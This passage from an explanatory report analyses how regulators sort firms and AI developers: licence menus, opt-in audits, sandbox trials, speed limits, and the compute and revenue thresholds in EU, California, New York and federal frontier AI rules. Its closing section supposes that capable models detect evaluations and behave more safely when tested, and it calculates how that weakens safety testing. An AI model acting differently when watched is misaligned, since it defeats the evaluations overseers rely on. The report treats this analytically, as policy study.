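Harm that is hard to trace causes a similar shortfall. If victims can prove only one case in four, damages have to be four times the harm to give the firm the right incentive, so the firm needs even more assets to pay them. Pollution charges don't depend on lawsuits, but the regulator still has to measure emissions. Stranlund, Chavez and Villena (2009), who study emissions taxes that may differ between firms, argue that the best policy includes enough enforcement to make every firm comply.

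A charge fixed in advance may also be wrong for some types. EfD Initiative's lecture notes *Asymmetric Information* consider a fee on emissions when each further unit does more damage than the last. Firms choose different emission levels, as they should, but one cost type emits too little and the other too much. A fixed limit does better if the damage per extra unit rises more steeply with emissions than the cost of cutting an extra unit rises with cuts.

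### Licences that lose money for bad products

A regulator may be able to make a harmful product unprofitable for a firm before anyone is hurt. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) propose a menu of licences for companies that sell access to AI models. The regulator can test a model's outputs but cannot look inside it. A company pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which sets how much it may earn depending on the test results. The regulator designs the licences so that no company with a non-compliant model can expect to recover its fee, while every company with a compliant model can find a profitable licence.

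Suppose the fee is 10, and a model is non-compliant if it makes errors in at least 10 per cent of cases. The regulator tests the model on 20 random cases. The licence lets the company earn up to 82 if the model makes no errors, and nothing otherwise. A model with a 10 per cent error rate passes about 12 per cent of the time, so its owner expects to earn just under 10 and stays out of the market. A model with a 5 per cent error rate passes about 36 per cent of the time, so its owner expects to earn about 29 and enters.

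The owner of the better model still loses its fee almost two-thirds of the time, and a cautious company might refuse the gamble. A longer test would help, but it would have to be enormous if failures are very rare. A model that fails once in a million uses passes a 20-case test 99.998 per cent of the time, so a licence that gives that model's owner no profit gives the owner of a flawless model almost none.

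Each model produces test results with certain probabilities, and a rule determines which of these probability distributions are non-compliant. Singh and colleagues prove that a perfect menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex, which makes it a *credal set*. Closed means that the set includes its own boundary, and convex means that any random mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant.

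A checklist often violates this condition. Suppose a rule requires an error rate below 10 per cent for both men and women. One model has an error rate of 16 per cent for men and zero for women, and another has the reverse. Both models fail. But a company that picks one at random for each user has an error rate of 8 per cent for both groups, so it passes.

The licences cannot handle this case, because a licence's value to the owner of the mixture is the average of its values to the owners of the two models. If the mixture can expect to earn more than the fee, at least one of the banned models can too. The regulator therefore has to either admit a model that breaks the rule or exclude a mixture that satisfies it. Singh and colleagues suggest that a cautious regulator could treat all such mixtures as non-compliant, though this would exclude some compliant companies.

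They regard the mixture as a way to evade the rule, since neither model has improved. That seems right if the rule is meant to guarantee the quality of each model. But if it is meant to protect users from high error rates, the mixture does protect them, and perhaps the law should allow it.

Singh and colleagues also ran experiments on synthetic and real-world data, with rules about fairness and about reliance on spurious features (patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it). They report that the results support the theory. These experiments can show that the licences reward the right models, but not that companies would respond as the theory predicts.

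### Fryer's two tracks and opt-in oversight

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, first published in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2026, Fryer argues that lawmakers have neglected what companies know and regulators don't. He says companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that chose better than people did, because the legal risk was too great. This is one adviser's testimony, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

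A summary of the article by aritang gives an example with two tracks. Companies on Track A have lighter duties but must open themselves fully to a certified auditor, which is a small burden for a safe company and ruinous for one with something to hide. Companies on Track B can keep their secrets but are strictly liable for harm, so they pay even if they were not careless, with penalties based on the full cost to society. Risky companies should therefore choose Track B.

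However, like all liability, Track B may be cheap for a company that could cause far more harm than it could pay for. The menu would then identify the dangerous company without making it much safer. Some safe companies would also choose Track B to protect trade secrets, so the choice would be only weak evidence of risk. Lawmakers could add compulsory insurance or some direct safety duties to Track B. According to the summary, the design is also harder if companies can secretly change their behaviour or don't know their own type.

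Other proposals let developers opt in to private oversight in exchange for protection from some lawsuits. California's SB 813 proposed such a scheme in 2025. According to the law firm Pillsbury, private bodies designated by the state's attorney general would have certified AI systems, and certification would have given developers an affirmative defence (a legal argument that can defeat a claim) against certain civil lawsuits.

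Such a reward can attract the wrong firms, because protection from lawsuits is worth most to those that expect to be sued. Suppose a safe developer expects to pay 2 in damages and a risky one 20. Applying for certification costs 5, and the certifier rejects 2 per cent of safe applicants and 30 per cent of risky ones. Applying then saves a safe developer 1.96 in damages on average and a risky one 14, so only the risky developer applies.

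If applying cost only 1 and rejected applicants also paid a penalty, the types would separate correctly only if the penalty was between about 43 and 48, a much narrower range than the 26.7 to 400 in the earlier example. Supporters of opt-in oversight can fairly reply that they want risky developers to join if the private body makes them safer. But the scheme then depends on the quality of the oversight, and the decision to join is no evidence that the developer is safe.

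Hadfield and Clark argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) that legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, while leaving the job to industry takes decisions about values away from democratically accountable bodies. Under their proposal, governments would require each company to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator of its choice. Risky companies would presumably look for the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to check the results each regulator achieves.

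### What California enacted

SB 813 changed considerably before it became law. By January 2026 it provided for a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026, along with AB 1405. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems, and that AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the laws cover.

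Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813, which he authored, as a voluntary framework. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AI companies do not need an audit to do business in California, but under one of the two laws an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm.

California therefore offers companies a choice, but hardly a menu of duties, because a company that declines an audit takes on no heavier duty in exchange. The possible reduction in liability gives companies some reason to volunteer, but a company cannot easily weigh that benefit against the cost of an audit unless it can tell in advance how much the audit will help it in court. The reduction would also be worth most to companies that expect lawsuits, as in the certification example.

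Auditors have the clearer choice of duties. All of them must register, and those that want the state to designate them as verification organisations can apply and meet further requirements. If competent auditors can meet those requirements more cheaply than incompetent ones, the designation could help AI companies and courts tell the two apart.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that a separate Californian regime would further fragment AI rules while national and international standards were still developing. But on 18 September Newsom signed an executive order that, according to Mondaq, brings some deadlines forward by about a year and raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies. If such placements became compulsory, those companies could no longer choose whether to accept outside scrutiny.

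## Learning a firm's type over time

A firm choosing from a menu reveals its type in a single choice. Regulators usually deal with the same firms for years, so they can also learn from what firms do and how products perform in trials. But a firm may change its conduct if it knows the regulator will draw conclusions from it.

### Setting the duty after firms have acted

*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) compares two ways of setting one duty for a whole industry when only the firms know what compliance costs them. Its main example is bank capital requirements. A precaution is worth *σ* to other people and costs some firms *c*ᴸ, which is less than *σ*, and others *c*ᴴ, which is more. Ideally only the low-cost firms would take the precaution, but the agency has to require it of every firm or of none.

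If the agency fixes the duty in advance (a rule, in Kaplow's sense), it has to rely on its best estimate, *p*, of the share of firms with low costs. Requiring the precaution yields an average net benefit of *σ* − *pc*ᴸ − (1 − *p*)*c*ᴴ, so the agency should require it when

*p* ≥ (*c*ᴴ − *σ*)/(*c*ᴴ − *c*ᴸ)

Suppose the precaution is worth 0.5 and costs a firm either 0.1 or 1. The agency should require it if at least 56 per cent of firms have low costs. If the agency thinks every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, its estimate is 50 per cent, so it requires nothing and society gains nothing. The agency will regret this if the true share turns out to be 80 per cent, because the requirement would have yielded 0.22 per firm.

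Under a standard, the agency says only that firms must take due care. Each firm decides whether to take the precaution, and the agency sees how many did before deciding what due care requires of everyone. Firms that did too little must then retrofit, which costs an extra 0.05, while those that did more than necessary can undo the precaution for the same amount.

With these numbers, there is an equilibrium in which low-cost firms take the precaution at once and high-cost firms wait. They act differently because each firm treats its own costs as evidence of other firms' costs. A low-cost firm infers that low costs are common and puts the chance of a strict requirement at about 70 per cent, while a high-cost firm puts it at about 20 per cent. The agency can therefore infer the share of low-cost firms from the number that acted.

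The agency imposes the strict requirement if the share of low-cost firms is above 55 per cent. If the share is 80 per cent, society gains 0.4 at each low-cost firm and loses 0.55 at each high-cost firm that has to retrofit, for an average gain of 0.21. If the share is 30 per cent, the agency chooses the lenient requirement and the low-cost firms undo their precautions, which wastes an average of 0.015 per firm. Averaged over all possible shares, the standard yields 0.076 per firm and the rule yields zero.

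An agency that knew the true share from the beginning could get 0.089 from a single requirement, so the standard recovers most of the loss from not knowing the share. The loss from applying the same requirement to every firm remains. If the agency could require the precaution only of low-cost firms, it would get 0.2.

The standard yields a smaller gain when the agency is less uncertain. In the example, the gain drops from 0.076 to 0.046 if middling shares are more likely than extreme ones. The standard also requires retrofitting to be cheap. If retrofitting cost more than 0.1, low-cost firms would not undo a precaution they had taken. The agency would always choose the lenient requirement, because those firms would keep the precaution anyway. Firms would foresee this, so none would take the precaution in the first place.

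Even when retrofitting is cheap, the example has a second equilibrium in which every firm waits. The agency then learns nothing, and its original estimate doesn't justify making the whole industry retrofit. The figure of 0.076 therefore holds only if firms settle on the better equilibrium, which a real agency can't guarantee.

### One large firm instead of many small ones

A small firm cannot noticeably change the agency's count, but if the industry consists of one firm, the agency's only evidence is that firm's first move. Kotowski and colleagues show that, with only two levels of care, this move can never separate the two types, because if a high-cost firm could win a lenient requirement by waiting, a low-cost firm would wait too.

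How much this matters depends on the cost of retrofitting. Suppose the precaution is now worth 0.75 and the firm is equally likely to have low or high costs. A rule that requires the precaution yields 0.2 on average. If retrofitting adds 0.7 to the cost of the precaution, a standard yields nothing. Once the firm has skipped the precaution, adding it would cost 0.8 even at a low-cost firm, which is more than it is worth. The firm knows that the agency won't insist, so it skips the precaution. A rule avoids this because the agency commits to requiring the precaution before the firm acts.

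But if retrofitting costs 0.15, the standard does better than the rule. The agency would require a retrofit if the firm had not taken the precaution, so the firm takes it at the outset. The agency then sets the lenient requirement. A high-cost firm undoes the precaution, while a low-cost firm keeps it, because undoing it would cost more than the 0.1 saved. The average net benefit is 0.25, and each type ends up with the right level of care. With many small firms, the standard has no advantage over the rule at retrofitting costs in this range, because no firm expects its own decision to make the agency stricter.

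Most industries lie between these two cases. Kotowski and colleagues suggest that a hybrid may often be best, in which a rule sets a minimum and a standard later decides whether firms must do more. They also point out that a charge for skipping the precaution would sort firms correctly without a rule or a standard, but they assume that political or administrative obstacles rule it out. In their model, the agency has to learn firms' costs but already knows the value of the precaution, which they admit may be a lot to ask.

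### Why a firm hides low costs

In that model the agency sets the duty once. If it can revise the duty every year, a firm that complies cheaply this year may face a heavier duty next year. *Consumer Standards as a Strategic Device to Mitigate Ratchet Effects* (Fiocco and Strausz, 2014) traces this *ratchet effect* to the regulator's inability to promise that it won't use what it learns against the firm.

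The earlier example of firms with different costs shows the effect. Every firm had *b* = 4, half had *c* = 1 and half had *c* = 4. The best type-specific duties were 4 for low-cost firms and 1 for high-cost firms, and the best uniform duty was 1.6. Suppose each low-cost firm can install a machine that saves it 0.5 a year but makes its low compliance costs obvious.

If the regulator can set a separate duty for each firm, a firm that installs the machine will face a duty of 4, which costs it 8 a year. The regulator can't tell the firms without the machine apart, so it gives them all a duty of 1.6, which costs a low-cost firm 1.28. So no low-cost firm installs the machine, and the regulator learns nothing and gives every firm a duty of 1.6. Its power to tailor duties only stops firms from saving money.

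A legislature could instead bind the regulator to one duty for the whole industry. Suppose ten of 20 firms have low costs. If one of the ten passed itself off as a high-cost firm, the common duty would fall only from 1.6 to about 1.51. That would save the firm 0.14 a year, less than the machine saves, so the firm installs the machine. Uniformity weakens the ratchet effect because each firm's duty depends on the industry average, which one firm can barely change. The average net benefit is still 3.2, compared with 5 under perfect sorting, but the regulator could not have reached 5 when firms expected a stricter duty if they revealed low costs.

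In an industry of two firms, one of each type, this protection disappears. The low-cost firm could lower the common duty from 1.6 to 1 by hiding its costs, which would save it 0.78, so it would do without the machine. Firms in a larger industry could also lower the common duty if they agreed to hide their costs. Uniformity may also make some firms too eager to show what they can do, because a firm with a cheap technique gains when the regulator forces its rivals to match it. DuPont, a leader in substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, planned to stop making those chemicals ahead of schedule, and some analysts suspected it hoped to speed up regulation that would hurt its competitors.

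Uniformity is unnecessary if the regulator can make a credible promise, such as a statute that fixes each firm's duty for ten years. It may also be unnecessary if firms have similar costs and compete. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche's *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* finds that a regulator's inability to make long-term commitments then does not matter if the firms' private information is correlated. This is probably because the regulator can judge each firm against its rivals, so a firm gains little by hiding its information.

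Fiocco and Strausz propose delegating regulation to an independent regulator that considers only consumers' interests. This works best when efficient firms are relatively likely. The pricing formula in the previous section implies that a low-cost firm would gain less from pretending to have high costs under such a regulator.

### Lobbying against a shared duty

Friedman and Heinle (2016) give another reason to require a regulator to set uniform duties. Firms may lobby for lighter duties, but when they all face the same duty, each would rather leave the lobbying to the others.

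Suppose *e* units of lobbying cost a firm *e*²/2, and each unit lightens the firm's own duty by an amount worth 2 to it. The firm then chooses 2 units. If 20 similar firms share one duty, lightening it by the same amount does twenty times as much damage to the public, so it presumably takes twenty times as much lobbying. Each unit is then worth only 0.1 to the firm that pays for it, so each firm chooses 0.1 units. Together, the 20 firms lighten the shared duty by a twentieth of what each would have achieved on its own duty.

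A trade association can undo this by making each firm lobby as though the whole industry's gain were its own. Every firm then returns to 2 units, and the duty shifts as far as before. A dominant firm also has little reason to leave lobbying to others, because it receives most of the benefit. Firms may also turn to lobbying over which firms the law covers, since an exemption benefits only the firms that get it.

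Even when uniformity reduces lobbying, it imposes the same duty on different firms. In Friedman and Heinle's analysis, uniformity is worthwhile if the firms are similar enough or the lobbying is costly enough to society. The variance formula measures how similar the firms are. In the earlier example, where 20 per cent of firms are dangerous, lobbying would have to cost society more than 5.12 per firm before a regulator that could observe types should give up sorting firms by type.

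### Trials when nobody knows the type

A firm may not know its own type. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer that has built an AI system whose harm to society is uncertain. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator, who can't observe how optimistic the developer is. Both can learn more from a trial with a limited number of users, but these users may cause harm meanwhile.

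In a simplified example with invented numbers, a million people could use a system in each of two periods. Each user gains 10 per period, which the developer can collect in the price. The system is either harmless or causes 40 of harm to other people per user per period. The regulator puts the chance that it is harmful at 50 per cent, and the developer puts it at 10 per cent. A trial with *n* users reveals whether the system is harmful with probability √(*n*/500,000), and a trial with 500,000 or more users always does.

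The regulator estimates that each user in the first period causes an expected harm of 20 and a gain of 10, so immediate release would be a mistake. But a trial that reveals whether the system is safe is worth 5 million, because half the time it shows that a million people can safely use the system in the second period. The best trial has 125,000 users. Its expected harm exceeds its gain by 1.25 million, but it has an even chance of revealing whether the system is safe, which is worth 2.5 million, so its expected net benefit is 1.25 million.

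| Policy | Users in the first period | Expected net benefit, by the regulator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| No regulation | 1,000,000 | −20 million |
| Tax on the harm that occurs | 1,000,000 | −5 million |
| Tax on the harm the regulator expects | 405,000 | 0.45 million |
| Trial with at most 125,000 users, then approval or withdrawal | 125,000 | 1.25 million |

A tax equal to the harm that occurs would work if the developer shared the regulator's beliefs. But this developer expects to pay only 4 per user, so it releases the system to everyone. If the harm turns out to be real, it withdraws the system in the second period, after a million people have used it.

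A tax on expected harm charges 20 per user at first, and after the trial it charges the harm per user that the regulator then expects. This stops the immediate release, but the developer still runs too large a trial. The developer thinks that any news from the trial has a 90 per cent chance of being good, so it values the information more than society does. The regulator could correct this by taxing more optimistic developers at a higher rate, but they would then pretend to be pessimistic, and the regulator couldn't tell who was pretending.

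To set the two-stage policy, the regulator needs only its own estimates. Every developer at least as optimistic as the regulator wants a trial at least as large as the regulator's limit, so the same limit holds all of them to the right size. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy reaches the social optimum in their model. It also still works when developers have limited liability, which would weaken a tax on actual harm. The taxes that fail are proportional to the number of users, but a tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer that exceeded the limit would work as well as the limit itself.

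All developers of such systems would follow the same procedure, but their final duties would depend on what the trial reveals. If the regulator put 1,000 systems like this one through the trial, it would expect to approve 250 as safe and withdraw 250 as harmful. The other 500 trials would reveal nothing, and the regulator would withdraw those systems too, although about half of them would be harmless. Guerreiro and colleagues stress that the trial produces information that neither the regulator nor the developer had, rather than screening developers as a menu does.

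The regulator must still classify products to some extent at the start, because it has to decide which ones need a trial. In the model, it allows immediate release if expected harm is low enough. It also has to decide how large each trial can be, and a limit that suits one kind of product may be far too high for another.

Regulators already use trials of this kind, often called *regulatory sandboxes*, in which firms test products on a limited number of customers under supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them for financial products in 2015, and Guerreiro and colleagues count more than 50 regulators that have since adopted the approach. They also cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as evidence that developers sometimes voluntarily limit a release to learn about its risks. This fits their model, in which a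 developer that would itself suffer from the harm may choose to run a trial, though one that tends to be larger than is best for society.

### What a trial has to be able to do

The two-stage policy depends on the regulator's ability to withdraw a harmful product. If the 125,000 trial users in the example keep the system whatever the regulator decides, the trial has an expected net loss of about 0.31 million. A smaller trial of about 26,000 users would still be worthwhile, with an expected net benefit of about 0.59 million.

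That calculation assumes that the system stays with the trial users. If they can copy it and pass it on, a limited trial may be as irreversible as a full release. Guerreiro and colleagues treat the fully irreversible case as one in which only the first period counts. The regulator then permits a product only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, and a trial has no value.

A trial must also be informative at a size that society can accept. In the model, the regulator learns much more from the first few users than from later ones, so every doubtful product is worth at least a small trial. But if a dangerous product causes a disaster for one user in a million, the chance of seeing it in a trial is roughly proportional to the number of users. A trial with 125,000 users would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding nothing. If the probability of learning the truth in the example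 rose in proportion to the number of users, a trial of any size would only break even, and if certainty took more than 500,000 users, no trial would be worth running.

Developers could also influence what a trial shows. In the model, the result depends on how many people take part and not on who they are or how the developer behaves. But a developer that wants approval would prefer careful users, and might support them better than later customers. The regulator may therefore need to choose the users or check how the developer treats them. The model also counts only the harm done by users, so it leaves out any harm during testing before release.

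Finally, the social optimum is calculated from the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right that the risk is only 10 per cent, immediate release with a tax on actual harm would yield an expected net benefit of 15 million, compared with only 5.25 million under the two-stage policy. A trial can settle the disagreement, but someone's estimate of the risk has to determine its size beforehand. If a developer is more pessimistic than the regulator, an upper limit can't make it run a larger trial.

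### Limits that move as the regulator learns

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator knows how informative a trial of a given size will be. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) drops that assumption. A firm develops a technology step by step and privately learns whether it is harmful, but the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or how quickly. Development is irreversible because nobody can unlearn how to build something. The regulator judges each policy by its result under the worst possible learning process.

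The best policy charges the firm a fixed fee to take part, lets it develop the technology up to a limit with no further tax, and then stops it completely. This leaves the firm free to stop early in response to bad news. The model assumes that the firm always wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, so if bad news makes the firm want to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. A subsidy for each further step could keep the firm going when it should stop.

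The limit is meant for firms that are optimistic enough to go ahead, but not optimistic enough for society to want them to. Suppose the next step gains 10 if the technology is safe and does 40 of harm if it is dangerous, and the odds of danger are 3 to 8. The firm bears half of the harm, so it weighs 10 against 3/8 of 20, which is 7.5, and goes ahead. Society weighs 10 against 3/8 of 40, which is 15, and would rather the firm stopped. Now suppose that each step without a disaster halves the odds of danger, but the possible harm doubles because the technology is more powerful. The comparison is then the same at every step. After ten such steps, the firm believes that the chance of danger is only about 1 in 2,700, but it still goes ahead when society would rather it stopped.

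A good record can therefore make a firm increasingly confident without ever justifying the next step. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that without a strict limit, such learning can make the regulator's worst-case result arbitrarily bad. A fixed limit is best only while the regulator's beliefs stay the same. If the regulator also learns, the limit should change with its beliefs and nothing else. A firm then can't raise the limit just by saying it is more confident, but it can by producing evidence that changes the regulator's beliefs.

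The regulator may learn things by waiting that it can't learn from a larger trial. A side effect that takes five years to appear won't show up in a one-month trial, however many people take part. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model learning both from expanding the technology and from waiting. Their answer is a cap on how far a firm may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. If the technology can't be withdrawn, expanding slowly at least preserves the option of going no further.

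The speed limit is also relevant to the ratchet effect because it does not depend on a promise the regulator would later want to break. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator who is unsure of both the firm's learning and its preferences. They show that, of the policies with the best worst-case result, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would still have reason to follow whatever the firm has done so far. Their proof covers technologies with a finite number of possible levels. The result still holds in a model where waiting also gives people time to develop safeguards.

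Both models protect against the worst case, so they may hold back a technology that is probably safe. The limits they set also depend on what the regulator knows. If the regulator has few experts and learns slowly, the limit will stay low for a long time, even for technologies the firm has good reason to think are harmless.

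## How frontier AI laws sort developers and models

Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit changes whenever the regulator learns something, but statutes change more slowly. The legislators who wrote the first frontier AI laws had to define categories before anyone had much experience with them. In the United States, they mostly used training compute to decide which models the law covers and revenue to decide which developers have the most duties.

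### The laws in December 2026

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted frontier AI laws, but the US Congress has not. The AI safety accord that six chief executives signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The table includes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, because its categories differ from the states' categories.

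| Law | Companies in scope | Companies with heavier duties | Main additional duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Those with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
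| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | Those with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Those with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, annual independent audit | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Two higher tiers, based on revenue and AI spending | Framework, audit and registration; for the top tier, a licensed verifier as well | Bill under revision |

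The EU's AI Act sorts models and has no revenue threshold. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users.

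The compute threshold therefore only determines who has the burden of proof. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has a reason to produce evidence, so the Commission does not have to test every model itself. But the developer of a dangerous model below the threshold has no reason to help, so the Commission has to find the model on its own.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sorts developers by training compute and then by revenue. Developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report with each new model, including details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar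 year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

The state laws have converged on these categories. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's original RAISE Act covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute. The final version, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, adopts California's definition. Illinois followed in the summer with a law that largely tracks the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill with the same two thresholds as these laws failed in the state Senate after the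 White House called it "unfixable".

The similarity saves developers money, because once they have calculated their training compute and revenue, they have more or less classified themselves in all three states.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, keeps the compute threshold but drops the $500 million one. It classifies a developer as "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and as "very large" if it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

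### What training compute misses

The gap between the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the American threshold of 10²⁶ matters less if developers keep finding more efficient ways to train. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, just above the European threshold, and less than that threshold a year later. At that rate, the lower threshold covers a given capability for only about 3.3 years longer than the higher one.

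As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold will cover more models, from poorer developers, while a fixed cost threshold will exempt larger and larger runs. At a price of one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million, so the compute and cost thresholds in New York's original test would have applied to the same models. If the price halves, that run costs $50 million, and the original test would have exempted it, while the amended law covers it.

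Compute seems a better measure of harm than cost, since what a model can do depends on the operations used to train it, not on their price. But as training becomes cheaper and more efficient, a fixed compute threshold will misclassify more developers. It will cover more developers that use a lot of compute poorly and exclude more that build capable models with little compute.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can then acquire capabilities without most of the compute that first produced them. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10²⁵ operations generating training data with a large model and then 6 × 10²⁵ training a small one on it. The total is above 10²⁶ if the data generation counts and well below if it doesn't. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification,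 but does not mention data generation. The preamble to the EU's Act includes it. Neither text clearly counts the compute used to train the larger model.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered frontier models and also models distilled from them, if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. California's definition has no such clause.

SB 53 never counts the compute that a model uses after training, although that compute can change what the model achieves. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of 200, and its user can check whether an attempt has worked. A user who makes a thousand independent attempts then has a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one success, but the model's training compute is the same as it would be for a single attempt.

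Whether some ways of undercounting compute work depends on how the law is drafted. The American definitions count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot escape them by switching to integer arithmetic. They deal less well with companies that share the work. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and its sister company continues the training with 8 × 10²⁵ more. The result is a frontier model, but California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that a "person" has used, and neither company has used enough. The law combines affiliates' revenue but not their compute. A court might well treat the two companies as one developer, but the text does not require it to.

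The same wording has the benefit that a small company does not become a frontier developer by fine-tuning somebody else's frontier model, because it has not itself used 10²⁶ operations.

The FRONTIER Act's drafters may have accidentally created a larger gap. The July text defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control.

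### What revenue and spending miss

California's two thresholds roughly correspond to the two types in the first section. Compute is a proxy for the harm a model could do, and revenue for the developer's ability to afford compliance. This sorting is a problem when a developer is above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold. The developer must publish the model's release date and languages, but the act does not require it to assess whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

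The federal bill would narrow this gap. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a transparency report requirement that includes risk assessments and applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposes a third way of combining the lines. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the company shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress, based on a policy framework it had published in June. The framework would cover a developer of very large models if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

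Three hypothetical developers illustrate the differences. Each has trained a model using well over 10²⁶ operations, and each developer's yearly figures have stayed the same for three years.

| Developer | Yearly figures | "Large" in California? | "Large" under the FRONTIER Act? | Covered by Anthropic's framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory funded by investors | $10 million revenue, $2 billion AI spending | No | No | Yes |
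| Industrial group with an AI division | $40 billion revenue, almost none from AI; $200 million AI spending | Yes | No | No |
| Company that sells AI services | $600 million AI revenue, $400 million AI spending | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The laboratory is the worrying case because it may well have the most capable model of the three, yet it escapes the heavier duties both in California and under the federal bill. It sells almost nothing, and the federal bill requires a developer to exceed both the revenue and the spending line. The revenue condition is hard to justify here, because a company that can spend $2 billion a year on AI can afford an audit. Anthropic's "either/or" test would cover the laboratory on its spending alone.

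David Sacks objects that the compute threshold in Anthropic's draft, 10²⁵ FLOP, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If the draft keeps the framework's revenue and spending tests, a start-up below both would not be covered, however much compute it used. The objection would be much stronger against a law that used only the compute threshold, because a run of 10²⁵ operations costs only $10 million at the price assumed above.

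Revenue is also a lagging measure. Suppose a developer that has already spent $1 billion starts selling in January and earns $50 million a month. California would classify it as large the following January, after the calendar year ends. The FRONTIER Act, which adds up the previous 36 months on the first day of each month, would classify it as large in March. But the Act could also keep a developer in that tier for up to three years after its business collapses.

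The bill counts money spent on "security" and "evaluation" as AI development spending, so a developer just below the $10 billion spending threshold could move into the top tier by testing its models more thoroughly. The effect is probably small compared with the cost of chips and staff, but the drafters could remove it by excluding safety work from the total.

### What capability tests miss

No American law in the table uses a capability test to decide who is covered. California sorts developers by compute and revenue. Each large developer then sorts its own models by capability, under a framework that must describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must comply with its own framework.

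This division saves the state the cost of testing. A serious evaluation of biological weapons risk, for example, takes specialists and time, and much of that cost is fixed, so it burdens small developers most. But the division also means that the company with the most to lose from a strict classification designs the test.

A capable model may also detect that it is being tested and behave more safely than in ordinary use. In the earlier example, a test with 90 per cent accuracy left a 2.7 per cent chance that a cleared product was dangerous. Suppose dangerous models detect half of all tests and behave harmlessly in those. The test then misses 55 per cent of dangerous models instead of 10 per cent, and the chance that a cleared model is dangerous rises to about 13 per cent. The regulator could previously rely on a clean result as long as missing a dangerous model was less than 36 times as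 harmful as a false alarm. That limit now falls to about 6.5 times.

Repeating the test may not help much, because a model that recognises a test once will probably recognise it again. Disguising the test as ordinary use would help more, though a convincing disguise adds to the cost. Outside testing is also becoming more difficult because, as the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute's director of US policy told AP, it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

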